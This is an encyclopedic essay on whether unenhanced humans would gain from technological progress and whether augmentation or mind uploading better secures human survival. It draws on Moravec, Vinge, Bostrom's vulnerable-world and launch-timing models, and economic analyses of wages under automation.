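# Would Unenhanced Humans Benefit from Technological Progress, and Is Augmentation or Uploading the Better Route to Human Survival?

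## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

Human augmentation and mind uploading are two proposals for how people might keep up with machines that think better than they do. Augmentation means using genetic changes, drugs or devices to raise a living person's abilities beyond the natural human range. Uploading means making a computer model of a person's brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would, with the aim that the person continues in the model. Much of the interest in both comes from the prospect of superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Some people see no need for either, holding that technology is not inherently harmful and that humans can benefit from very capable machines without being enhanced or uploaded.

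Discussions of the subject tend to mix three questions: how people who kept their present minds would fare, whether people should change themselves, and, if they do, whether it is better to augment or to upload. The answers are fairly independent. Unchanged people might live in comfort and still want better memories. They might also live badly and get no help from augmentation, because an augmented brain could trail the machines by almost as much as an ordinary one. A route could also suit the person who takes it and endanger everybody who doesn't.

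In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) quote the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who said in 2017 that humans can avoid being outmoded by AI through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". His remark combines a forecast about unchanged people, a recommendation to change and a choice of route. Somebody could accept the forecast and reject the rest.

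### How the debate began

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case for uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article drawn from the book, he began by estimating how much computing a brain does. The retina has about a million output fibres, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program of the time needed at least 100 instructions to produce one result. Moravec therefore equated the retina with a billion instructions a second, and multiplied by 10,000 to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. Since the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure in a little over two decades and a personal computer in four.

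He was troubled by the prospect of being left out. A long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if people had to spend it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". He rejected genetic engineering because engineered people would still be made of protein and think with neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He called such a superhuman a "second-rate kind of robot". Moving a brain into a robot body would not help either, because the brain would be no more intelligent than before. The remaining option was to move the mind out of the brain. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, published in *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) read the book as a request to redraw the tree of life from the roots.

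Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the other route in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He pointed out that AI was only one way to get there. The alternative, which he called intelligence amplification, was to build on human minds, and he thought this was probably easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He used the term broadly, to include direct links between brain and computer, human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software for group work and the internet itself.

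Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also the safer route, but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers objected that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge himself worried that humans carry the effects of millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one.

Through the 1990s, the argument was mostly among enthusiasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes the organisations they formed. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's mailing list attracted people such as the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson, whose 1994 essay examined the economics of uploads. Extropianism had a libertarian flavour at first, and self-transformation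 was among its principles. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement academic respectability. Transhumanists wanted to make enhancement safely available to everyone, but they never agreed on whether a person would survive being uploaded.

The question returned to general discussion as AI systems became more capable. By 2020, as Turner and Schneider report, researchers and journalists were discussing a merger with AI as a way to escape technological unemployment and to live much longer. Musk had by then founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. The company announced its first human implant in 2024, in work aimed mainly at people with paralysis. So far, AI has advanced much faster than any means of raising a healthy brain above the human range, contrary to Vinge's guess that augmentation would be easier. Uploading remains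 almost entirely theoretical.

### The people and the routes

An unenhanced human is a person whose mental capacities lie within the present natural human range, whatever tools or medicine they use. Augmentation takes a living biological person beyond that range. It might use drugs, genetic methods (such as altering genes so that parents have cleverer children), or devices, especially the brain-computer interface (BCI), which reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both.

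Uploading produces a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular brain, and the mind that runs on it is called an upload. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes several methods. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to a single neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it, until no original neurons remain. Non-destructive uploading would need a scanner that could record the activity of neurons and synapses from outside the skull, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.

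A destructive scan leaves an upload but no brain, while a non-destructive scan leaves both, so there are two candidates for being the original person. In gradual replacement, there is no obvious moment at which the original person stops existing. Whether anybody survives any of these procedures is a separate dispute.

Uploading does not by itself make anyone cleverer. In Moravec's story, the new computer has a speed control, which stays at "slow" during the transfer to keep pace with the old brain. The gain comes afterwards, when the upload turns up the speed.

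### Treatment and enhancement

Bioethicists draw the line between treatment and enhancement in a different place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) defines enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. This working definition classifies uses rather than technologies, so surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. The developers of nearly any enhancement can therefore find a medical use to justify testing and selling it.

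It is hard to define what health requires. One approach lets the medical professions decide, but they have often expanded to cover new problems, and their conventions give no principled reason to exclude anything. Another approach takes normal function as the standard, meaning what people of similar age and sex can do. An intervention can then exceed what health requires to different degrees. It might bring someone to the top of their own potential, past the range they were born with, to the top of their group, to the top of the species, or beyond what any human can do. Vaccines are a problem for this standard because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal level, yet doctors regard them as ordinary medicine.

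The usual reply is to distinguish treatment from enhancement by disease instead. Growth hormone is treatment for a patient with a diagnosed deficiency and enhancement for one with normal levels. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Therapy vs Enhancement* reports that the US President's Council on Bioethics defined therapy in a similar way, as treating people with known diseases, disabilities or impairments to try to restore them to a normal state. But a healthy person who gets a vaccine has no diagnosis, so vaccines remain an awkward case.

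Some philosophers do not distinguish enhancement from therapy, and count as enhancement any biological or psychological change that improves a person's chances of a good life. A reviewer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) complains that this definition could cover all good medical practice, along with much of nutrition, sports training and study. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, finds shortcomings in using nature, therapy or disease to set limits on enhancement.

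We can compare people and machines without settling most of this dispute. The important boundary is the top of the human range, and augmentation begins beyond it. A drug that gave a forgetful man the memory of the best natural memoriser alive would enhance him in the bioethicists' sense, but he would still be an unenhanced human as defined above.

### Three hard cases

Vinge would have called a woman with a phone and an AI assistant amplified, since he remarked in 1993 that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Turner and Schneider also list phones, diaries and the internet among the methods of enhancement. There is even an argument that the phone is part of her mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) defends the view that the environment can play an active part in driving thought, so the mind need not stop at the skull.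 The philosopher Brie Gertler splits the paper's argument in two. The first part holds that processing outside the brain can belong to a person's mind, which she illustrates with a calculator that somebody keeps clipped on at all times and consistently uses. The second, which she finds more contentious, holds that even particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. It relies on the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up in a notebook what other people would remember.

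Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, we have good reasons to count the woman as unenhanced. If using a phone counted as enhancement, a very large part of humanity would already be enhanced, and it would be hard to find the unenhanced people the question is about. Also, an assistant that can do a task with her can often do it without her, so what they achieve together is a poor guide to what she contributes.

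If medicine stops a man from ageing, it is hard to say whether he is enhanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives longer life as a standard example of enhancement. Compared with other ninety-year-olds, a man of ninety whose memory is restored to what it was at twenty-five is well beyond normal function. But plenty of twenty-five-year-olds have such a memory, so his mental capacities are within the natural range and he is unenhanced. He might in time know more than anyone has ever known, which fits the definition a little awkwardly. Vinge expected the opposite problem. He wrote that a mind that stayed at the same capacity for a few thousand years would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.

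A person who has had half her brain replaced by devices is not an upload, because part of her mind still runs on neurons. If each device does exactly what the lost tissue did, she thinks no better than before, so by the test of capacity she is unenhanced, although she is halfway along the gradual route to uploading. If the devices are faster or remember more, she is augmented. So how far a mind exceeds the human range can change without changing how much of it runs on living tissue, and vice versa.

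Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, imagined a procedure that begins as augmentation and ends as uploading. A surgeon cuts the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain and attaches both ends to an outside computer. At first the computer only relays and monitors the signals. Later it learns to think like the two halves and adds messages of its own, which makes it a BCI and the patient an augmented human. As the brain dies of natural causes, the computer takes over the lost functions until the patient is an upload. Turner and Schneider draw the practical line between devices that supplement intact brain tissue and devices that replace it. They recommend against replacement, in case the mind turns out to be the brain.

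### Benefit and survival

Whether unenhanced people would "benefit" depends on what one measures. Absolute welfare is how well a life goes, in health, income, years and enjoyment, compared with how it would have gone otherwise. Relative position is how much a person has, or can do, compared with others. It matters most for positional goods, such as the best seat in a theatre, whose value to the holder depends on having more than others do. A third measure is control over one's future, meaning whether a person's choices, votes and property still affect what happens to them. Disempowerment is the loss of that influence over the economy, the state and culture by humans in general, whether suddenly or gradually.

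An example with invented figures shows how much these can differ. Suppose that unenhanced people receive all the world's income today, and that in a hundred years the economy is a thousand times larger and they receive one per cent of it. If their number has not changed, they are on average ten times richer, but the owners of the other 99 per cent will outbid them for any house by the sea. If those owners also write the laws, unenhanced people will stay comfortable only as long as the owners want them to. A country that kept advanced machines out could have the opposite result. As long as its neighbours left it alone, its people would keep their top position and govern themselves, but they would go without the cures that the machines made possible.

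Moravec complained that clever machines would speak to humans in baby-talk. His concern was humans' position relative to the machines rather than their survival, since the people in his scenario live for aeons. In Vinge's best case, people who stay unaltered give up control. He hoped they would be treated well, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", but they could have that appearance without any real control.

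"Survival" is also ambiguous, because what survives could be an individual, the species or human values. Suppose everyone on Earth goes through destructive uploading. The biological species ends, but every individual survives if Chalmers's optimistic view of uploading is true. If the pessimistic view is true, everyone has died and been replaced by copies who share their values. Now suppose machines feed and protect a few million unchanged people but use the rest of the solar system for purposes no human would recognise. Those individuals and the species survive, but human values no longer guide most of what happens.

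Moravec wanted the first kind of survival, and asked whether "you and I, personally" could share in the world to come. But he also predicted that uploads would trade and merge memories until each mostly remembered other people's experiences, and that life, death and identity would then lose their present meaning. Vinge saw a similar difficulty for anyone who lives indefinitely by growing, because a mind that had become great enough might feel no kinship with the person it began as.

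## Is technology harmful in itself?

People who expect to benefit from very capable machines without changing themselves usually start from the claim that technology is not harmful by nature. The argument for this claim is that technologies hurt people through particular uses, accidents or institutions, and that uses, safety practices and institutions can change while the technology stays the same. If both premises are true, the harm isn't inherent in the technology, and people who find a use for it may be able to benefit.

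Nuclear fission fits the argument well, because the same chain reaction drives reactors and bombs. The United States destroyed two cities with it in 1945. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since, even though the physics is the same and the world held about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. The harm from accidents can also depend on how well people understand what they build. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people, and a better calculation could have spared many of them.

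The conclusion is only that people can benefit from technology. It doesn't follow that they will, that the people harmed will be the ones who gain, or that anyone can get from the present arrangement to a better one. Also, each technology might be safe under some arrangement even if no single arrangement makes them all safe. Free exchange of results, for instance, speeds up medicine but could also help a murderer learn how to make a virus.

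The argument does not depend on the slogan that technology is neutral, meaning that a tool favours no use and no group over any other. A landmine is far better at maiming people than at anything else, so it is not neutral, but it hurts nobody while it sits in a locked store.

### Two centuries of gains

Technological progress can benefit unenhanced humans, because it already has. Around 1800, about 43 per cent of children died before the age of five, according to Gapminder estimates published by Our World in Data. The United Nations put the figure for 2023 at 3.7 per cent. The historian James Riley estimated that world life expectancy at birth was 28.5 years in 1800, and it is now about 73. The economists François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson found that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 84 per cent in 1820 to 24 per cent in 1992. The World Bank, which uses a different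 poverty line, now puts the share at about a tenth.

The early figures are reconstructions from patchy records. Bourguignon and Morrisson's estimates also show the number of extremely poor people rising from about 0.9 billion to 1.3 billion even as their share fell, because the population grew about fivefold. Technology wasn't the only cause of the gains, since people had to build the clinics and pay for the water mains. Still, it is hard to see how child deaths could have fallen by more than nine-tenths without vaccines, clean water and fertiliser, and the people who benefited had ordinary human minds.

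### When the gains went elsewhere

For most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. Thomas Malthus described the mechanism in 1798. A better plough raises incomes, so more children survive, more people share the same land, and incomes fall back towards subsistence. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this on data for the years 1 to 1500. They found that societies with better technology and more productive land had denser populations, but not measurably higher incomes per person.

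The Industrial Revolution eventually broke the pattern, though British workers' wages lagged behind output for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the real wage (the wage adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent, with no growth in the real wage from 1800 to 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845, about when it was ending.

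In Allen's model, the process that caused the pause also ended it. New machinery increased the demand for capital, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income doubled to more than 40 per cent, while labour's fell from about 60 per cent to around half. Owners invested part of these profits. By mid-century, the capital stock had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise along with productivity.

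Economic historians still argue about the figures. Gregory Clark thinks workers' real incomes grew faster than output per head, so workers were the winners. Allen finds neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers bought different goods from the ones they made, and wages roughly kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a historical case of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share.

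So it is uncertain whether capitalists took the workers' share. But workers' living standards lagged behind output for decades, according to Allen's and Crafts's figures. Someone who started work in 1800 and died in 1840 would have seen little of the improvement in the two-century averages.

### Systems that people must adapt to

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, would have rejected the second premise. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean all the methods that people arrive at rationally and adopt for their efficiency, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. He thought that techniques depend on one another so closely that nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad. Firms and states that decline a more efficient method lose to those that adopt it, so they have little choice, and people then have to adapt to the methods.

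Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs, made a similar argument in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995). His best example is the car. When cars first appeared, nobody had to own one, and people who preferred walking lost nothing. But as more people chose to drive, shops and workplaces moved further apart, until most people needed a car to live normally and had to accept licensing, insurance and traffic. An augmentation that everyone was at first free to refuse could become necessary in the same way.

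The usual reply is that societies have changed course before. Dutch cities that had given their streets to cars began to take space back for bicycles in the 1970s. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country has now stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. These cases refute the claim that nobody can sort good uses from bad ones. They don't show that sorting is easy, because the harms were measurable, substitutes existed and no country gave up much military or economic power by complying. They also don't refute Kaczynski's point about individuals, because a person who wanted to go on walking everywhere needed the city's support to do so.

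Having to adapt to technology also doesn't necessarily make people worse off. A parent in 1900 had little choice about living in an industrial society, but was much less likely to lose a child than a parent in 1800. Ellul and Kaczynski would answer that a longer life doesn't make up for lost freedom. Mortality data can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what counts as a benefit.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued more carefully against the view that technology is neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In some cases, a design favours one group although another design was available. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated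 32,000 jobs. Winner didn't think anyone had planned this. In other cases, the technology works only under a certain kind of politics. His example is the atomic bomb, which no society can safely keep without a strict chain of command.

The tomato harvester, if anything, supports the argument, because the university could have spent its money on machines for small farms. The bomb is harder to reconcile with it. If a technology works only under certain institutions, people can't freely change those institutions while keeping the technology, so the second premise holds only within limits. It still doesn't follow that the technology does more harm than good. Anyone arguing that unenhanced people have good prospects would have to ask what institutions superintelligent machines would need, and whether ordinary people could live well under those institutions.

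### Discoveries that are ruinous by default

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. We can't put a ball back, because nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

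He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this in the 1930s could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In his optimistic version, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, execute people for possessing them and police every home. In the pessimistic version, there is a civil war fought with nuclear weapons.

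Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them too. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

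The "unless" clause makes the hypothesis compatible with the argument it seems to refute, because whether a black ball ruins a civilization depends on that civilization's institutions, as the first premise requires. This is little comfort, though, because Bostrom thinks that general protection would take real-time surveillance of the whole world and much stronger global governance, which many people would consider serious harms in themselves. A technology could be harmless under some conceivable institutions and still leave us with no good institutions to choose from.

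The urn argument also weakens the historical record as evidence. Only a civilization that had drawn no black ball could look back over two centuries of progress, so the record would look equally good whether black balls were absent or just rare. The record also covers humanity as a whole, so it can hide disasters for particular groups. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who did not invent them. Unenhanced people living among superior minds might be in a similar position, with those minds making the inventions.

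### Keeping things roughly as they are

Longtermists give great weight to future generations because so many people may yet live. Some conclude that humanity should keep living roughly as it did in 2010. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, about 10^16 people could live for a century each, even without space settlement or digital minds. These longtermists may therefore see no reason to risk those lives on a technological transformation. Those who think preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness have another reason for caution, because more minds means more beings that can suffer.

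The world wasn't safe in 2010. It had nuclear weapons and the beginnings of synthetic biology, and a society that stopped inventing would also stop finding protections against them. That society would have to enforce the halt everywhere, for a very long time, with something like the worldwide policing that Bostrom describes. People now alive would go without new cures. Advocates of a halt can reply that a delay of a few centuries is tiny next to a billion years.

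A narrower proposal is to stop work on more general AI but continue with medicine and all other technology, which would avoid much of the loss. The remaining disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about whose lives count. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that the universe could support 10^58 human lives if they ran on computers. A permanent halt would be an enormous loss if those lives count fully, but a much smaller one if only biological beings can be persons.

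### Does the past carry over?

Every technology in the two-century record needed human workers. Machines made workers more productive, so employers had reason to compete for them once there was enough capital, and this is how Allen's pause ended. If machines can do the work without people, more capital might not raise wages at all, and the pause might never end. The usual cautionary example is working horses, which engines did not make more productive. Governments would also depend less on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which is one way disempowerment could happen gradually.

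Past gains are therefore weak evidence about future incomes, because their main cause may disappear. They are stronger evidence about medicine. A vaccine works equally well in someone who has no job, and once researchers have found a cure, making another dose is often cheap. The campaign that ended smallpox in the 1970s reached some of the poorest people in the world, whose labour was of little economic value to the countries that helped pay for it. But the main donors had their own reason to pay. They had eliminated smallpox at home, but as long as it survived abroad they had to keep spending money on protection against imported cases.

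### A calculation for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most explicit attempt to say how much risk such medical gains would justify. Considering only people who already exist, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine would cure disease and reverse ageing, and everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The argument doesn't depend on uploading, so the people who gain could keep the minds they have.

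In the simplest version, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and a launch kills everyone with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 years is more than the 40 years expected without it, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The next version allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which it declines. A launch after t years then gives an expected number of remaining years of

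E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, that threshold is about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3 per cent, because each year of waiting makes the launch much safer.

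The table gives some of the resulting waiting times. The second figure in each cell applies a 3 per cent discount rate, meaning people value a year of life 3 per cent less for each year it lies in the future.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | now / now | now / never | now / never |
| 1% | now / now | now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
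| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

(One published entry looks like a misprint. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years without discounting, but its own formula gives about 31.)

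The figure of 97 per cent depends heavily on its assumptions. With the 3 per cent discount rate, the same formulas put the limit for a now-or-never launch at about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72 per cent. The more elaborate versions add risk aversion and allow safety research to speed up once there is a finished system to study. In these versions, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

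Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have mostly challenged its moral assumptions. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper leaves out future generations, who would never exist if everyone died. In a LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he wouldn't endorse that view as the whole truth. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on the moral view. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction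 less likely.

People alive today also want things other than years of healthy life, such as a future for their children. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch, and complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom answered that a patient also decides for himself whether to have surgery, and can still use an analysis of the odds. That is a fair point, but a patient who accepts a risky operation doesn't impose the risk on everyone else.

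Others asked why superintelligence should be the only way to a longer life. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing by other means would justify waiting longer to launch it. He writes that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years.

For unenhanced people, the most doubtful assumption is that a launch has only two outcomes, death for everyone or rejuvenation for everyone. One LessWrong reader feared that a powerful few would control the machines and keep everybody else in servitude. A milder failure, in which only some people get the treatment, also changes the calculation. Suppose a tenth of the population gets it and the rest keep their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the simple model still justifies a risk of up to 77 per cent.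 But a person who expects to be among the other nine-tenths gains no years from the launch and, by the model's own reasoning, should accept no risk.

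## Could unenhanced people still earn a living?

Most people pay for food, housing and medicine with their wages, so their share in any future abundance depends partly on whether anyone will still pay for their work. The best-known argument that someone will is a theorem in *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019), which finds that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. The paper also finds that the average wage will rise if investment goods, such as machinery, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as most price data suggest they have. If people can move freely between occupations, every worker gains, because wages in different jobs then rise and fall together.

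The discussion-paper version, Caselli and Manning (2017), *Robot Arithmetic*, sets out the assumptions:

- Returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles output.
- The interest rate stays the same, however much equipment people want.
- Markets are perfectly competitive, so the price of a good equals its cost.
- Workers divide their spending among goods in the same proportions, whatever they earn.
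- The number of workers is fixed, and the comparison is between economies that have finished adjusting.

Even under these assumptions, some workers can end up much worse off. The average wage can rise while most wages fall, and there may be no demand for some kinds of labour at any wage.

### Why cheaper production raises pay

The simplest case has one good and one kind of worker. Suppose the good sells for 1 dollar, and one unit takes *a* hours of labour and the use of *b* dollars' worth of equipment for a year. If *w* is the hourly wage and *R* is the yearly cost of a dollar's worth of equipment (interest plus wear), competition makes cost equal to price:

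wa + Rb = 1

Now somebody finds a method that costs less than a dollar at the old wage. Firms that use it make a profit, so they expand and compete for workers. The number of workers is fixed and the interest rate doesn't move, so only a higher wage can bring the cost back up to a dollar. Writing *c* for the cost of one unit and *θ* for the state of technology, the change in the wage is

dw/dθ = −(∂c/∂θ) / (∂c/∂w)

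This is positive, because better technology lowers the cost and a higher wage raises it. Workers get the whole gain, even if the new method needs less labour per unit.

The table gives an invented example. Each figure is the highest hourly wage, in dollars, that a firm using that method can pay without making a loss. Firms compete for workers, so the wage in each column is the highest figure among the methods people know.

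| Method | Inputs per unit | Equipment costs 10% a year | 16% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 hours, no equipment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Old factory | 30 minutes, 2 dollars of equipment | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| New factory | 15 minutes, 4 dollars of equipment | 2.40 | 1.44 | 0.80 | none |

The new factory needs half as much labour per unit as the old one, but twice as much equipment. When equipment costs 10 per cent a year, inventing the new factory still raises the wage, from 1.60 to 2.40. But if the rush to buy equipment pushes its cost up to 16 per cent, the wage drops to 1.44, less than workers earned before the invention.

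The economist Herbert Simon made both halves of this argument in 1965, according to a post on the economics blog Digitopoly. He thought that technology could lower real wages only by making capital scarce and driving up interest rates. Something like this may have happened in Britain during Engels' pause, when wages stagnated and the return on capital roughly doubled. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason for new technology to raise the interest rate in the long run. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll said that the result no longer holds in a model he had with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, because the supply of capital in it responds less than perfectly to demand.

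Full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as humans, causes a more serious problem. Suppose a machine can make the good with 5 dollars of equipment and no labour. If equipment costs 10 per cent of its value a year, the good costs 50 cents to make. That cost includes no wages, so higher wages can't raise it back to a dollar. If the interest rate stayed fixed, people would build machines without end. Caselli and Manning call this limit "total abundance", in which wages and prices both fall to zero, and say that their method is not suited to analysing it.

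A more natural outcome is that equipment earns more. Its yearly cost rises to 20 per cent, where the machine only breaks even, and the best wage anyone can offer is then 1.20 dollars. If a better machine needs only 2.50 dollars of equipment, the break-even point is 40 per cent, and people do best working by hand for 50 cents. The assumption of a constant interest rate fails because anyone who wants more labour can build a machine, so labour is no longer scarce in the way the theorem requires.

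In this example, nobody can earn less than 50 cents an hour, because working by hand needs no equipment. Land can remove that protection because it is a fixed factor, an input whose supply nobody can expand. Doubling the workers and equipment no longer doubles output. The cost of the good now includes rent, and savings on other inputs can go to landowners instead of workers. Suppose working by hand also requires land, and machine owners bid up the rent from nothing to 80 cents per unit. That leaves 20 cents for two hours of work, or 10 cents an hour. Caselli and Manning accept this possibility and give the example of a rare mineral that robots require, whose owners could take the gains.

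### Comparative advantage

Optimists about human work often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. Suppose a machine can write 100 programs or bake 10 loaves in an hour, and a person can write one program or bake one loaf. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten programs for every loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells each loaf for five programs, an hour's work brings in five programs instead of one. The machine's owner also gains, because they get a loaf for five programs instead of giving up ten to bake it.

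So people are better off trading than refusing to trade. But this doesn't guarantee any particular wage, because they might be very poor without trade and only slightly less poor with it. Suppose a machine hour costs 1 dollar and does ten human hours of work. No employer will then pay a person more than 10 cents an hour. Machines would also make many goods cheaper, so 10 cents might buy more than it does now. But people need land for housing and food, and rents might not fall. Comparative advantage does nothing to keep pay above the subsistence wage, which is the lowest wage a worker can survive on.

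Human wages could be higher if computing power is scarce, because a machine hour then costs whatever the highest bidder will pay for it. If a machine can do a person's hour of work in six minutes and a drug company will pay 500 dollars for a machine hour, those six minutes cost 50 dollars. The limit on the person's hourly wage therefore rises from 10 cents to 50 dollars. Human pay depends on how many machines there are, as well as on how good they are.

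By one measure, the world still has little computing capacity compared with its human brains. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, citing an estimate from 2023, and the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. On these figures, all the world's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion. This comparison is a weak guide to particular jobs, because a computer can need far fewer operations than a brain for the same task, as it does in arithmetic. High prices for computing also give people a reason to build more computers, which lowers the value of each machine hour.

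### What happened to the horses

The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a Department of Agriculture report, counts 14.5 million in 1940, 7.8 million in 1950 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. For some operations, a tractor cut a farmer's running costs per acre by as much as half. Working animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, whose owners often couldn't afford a tractor. But by 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used working animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food was about 40 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms.

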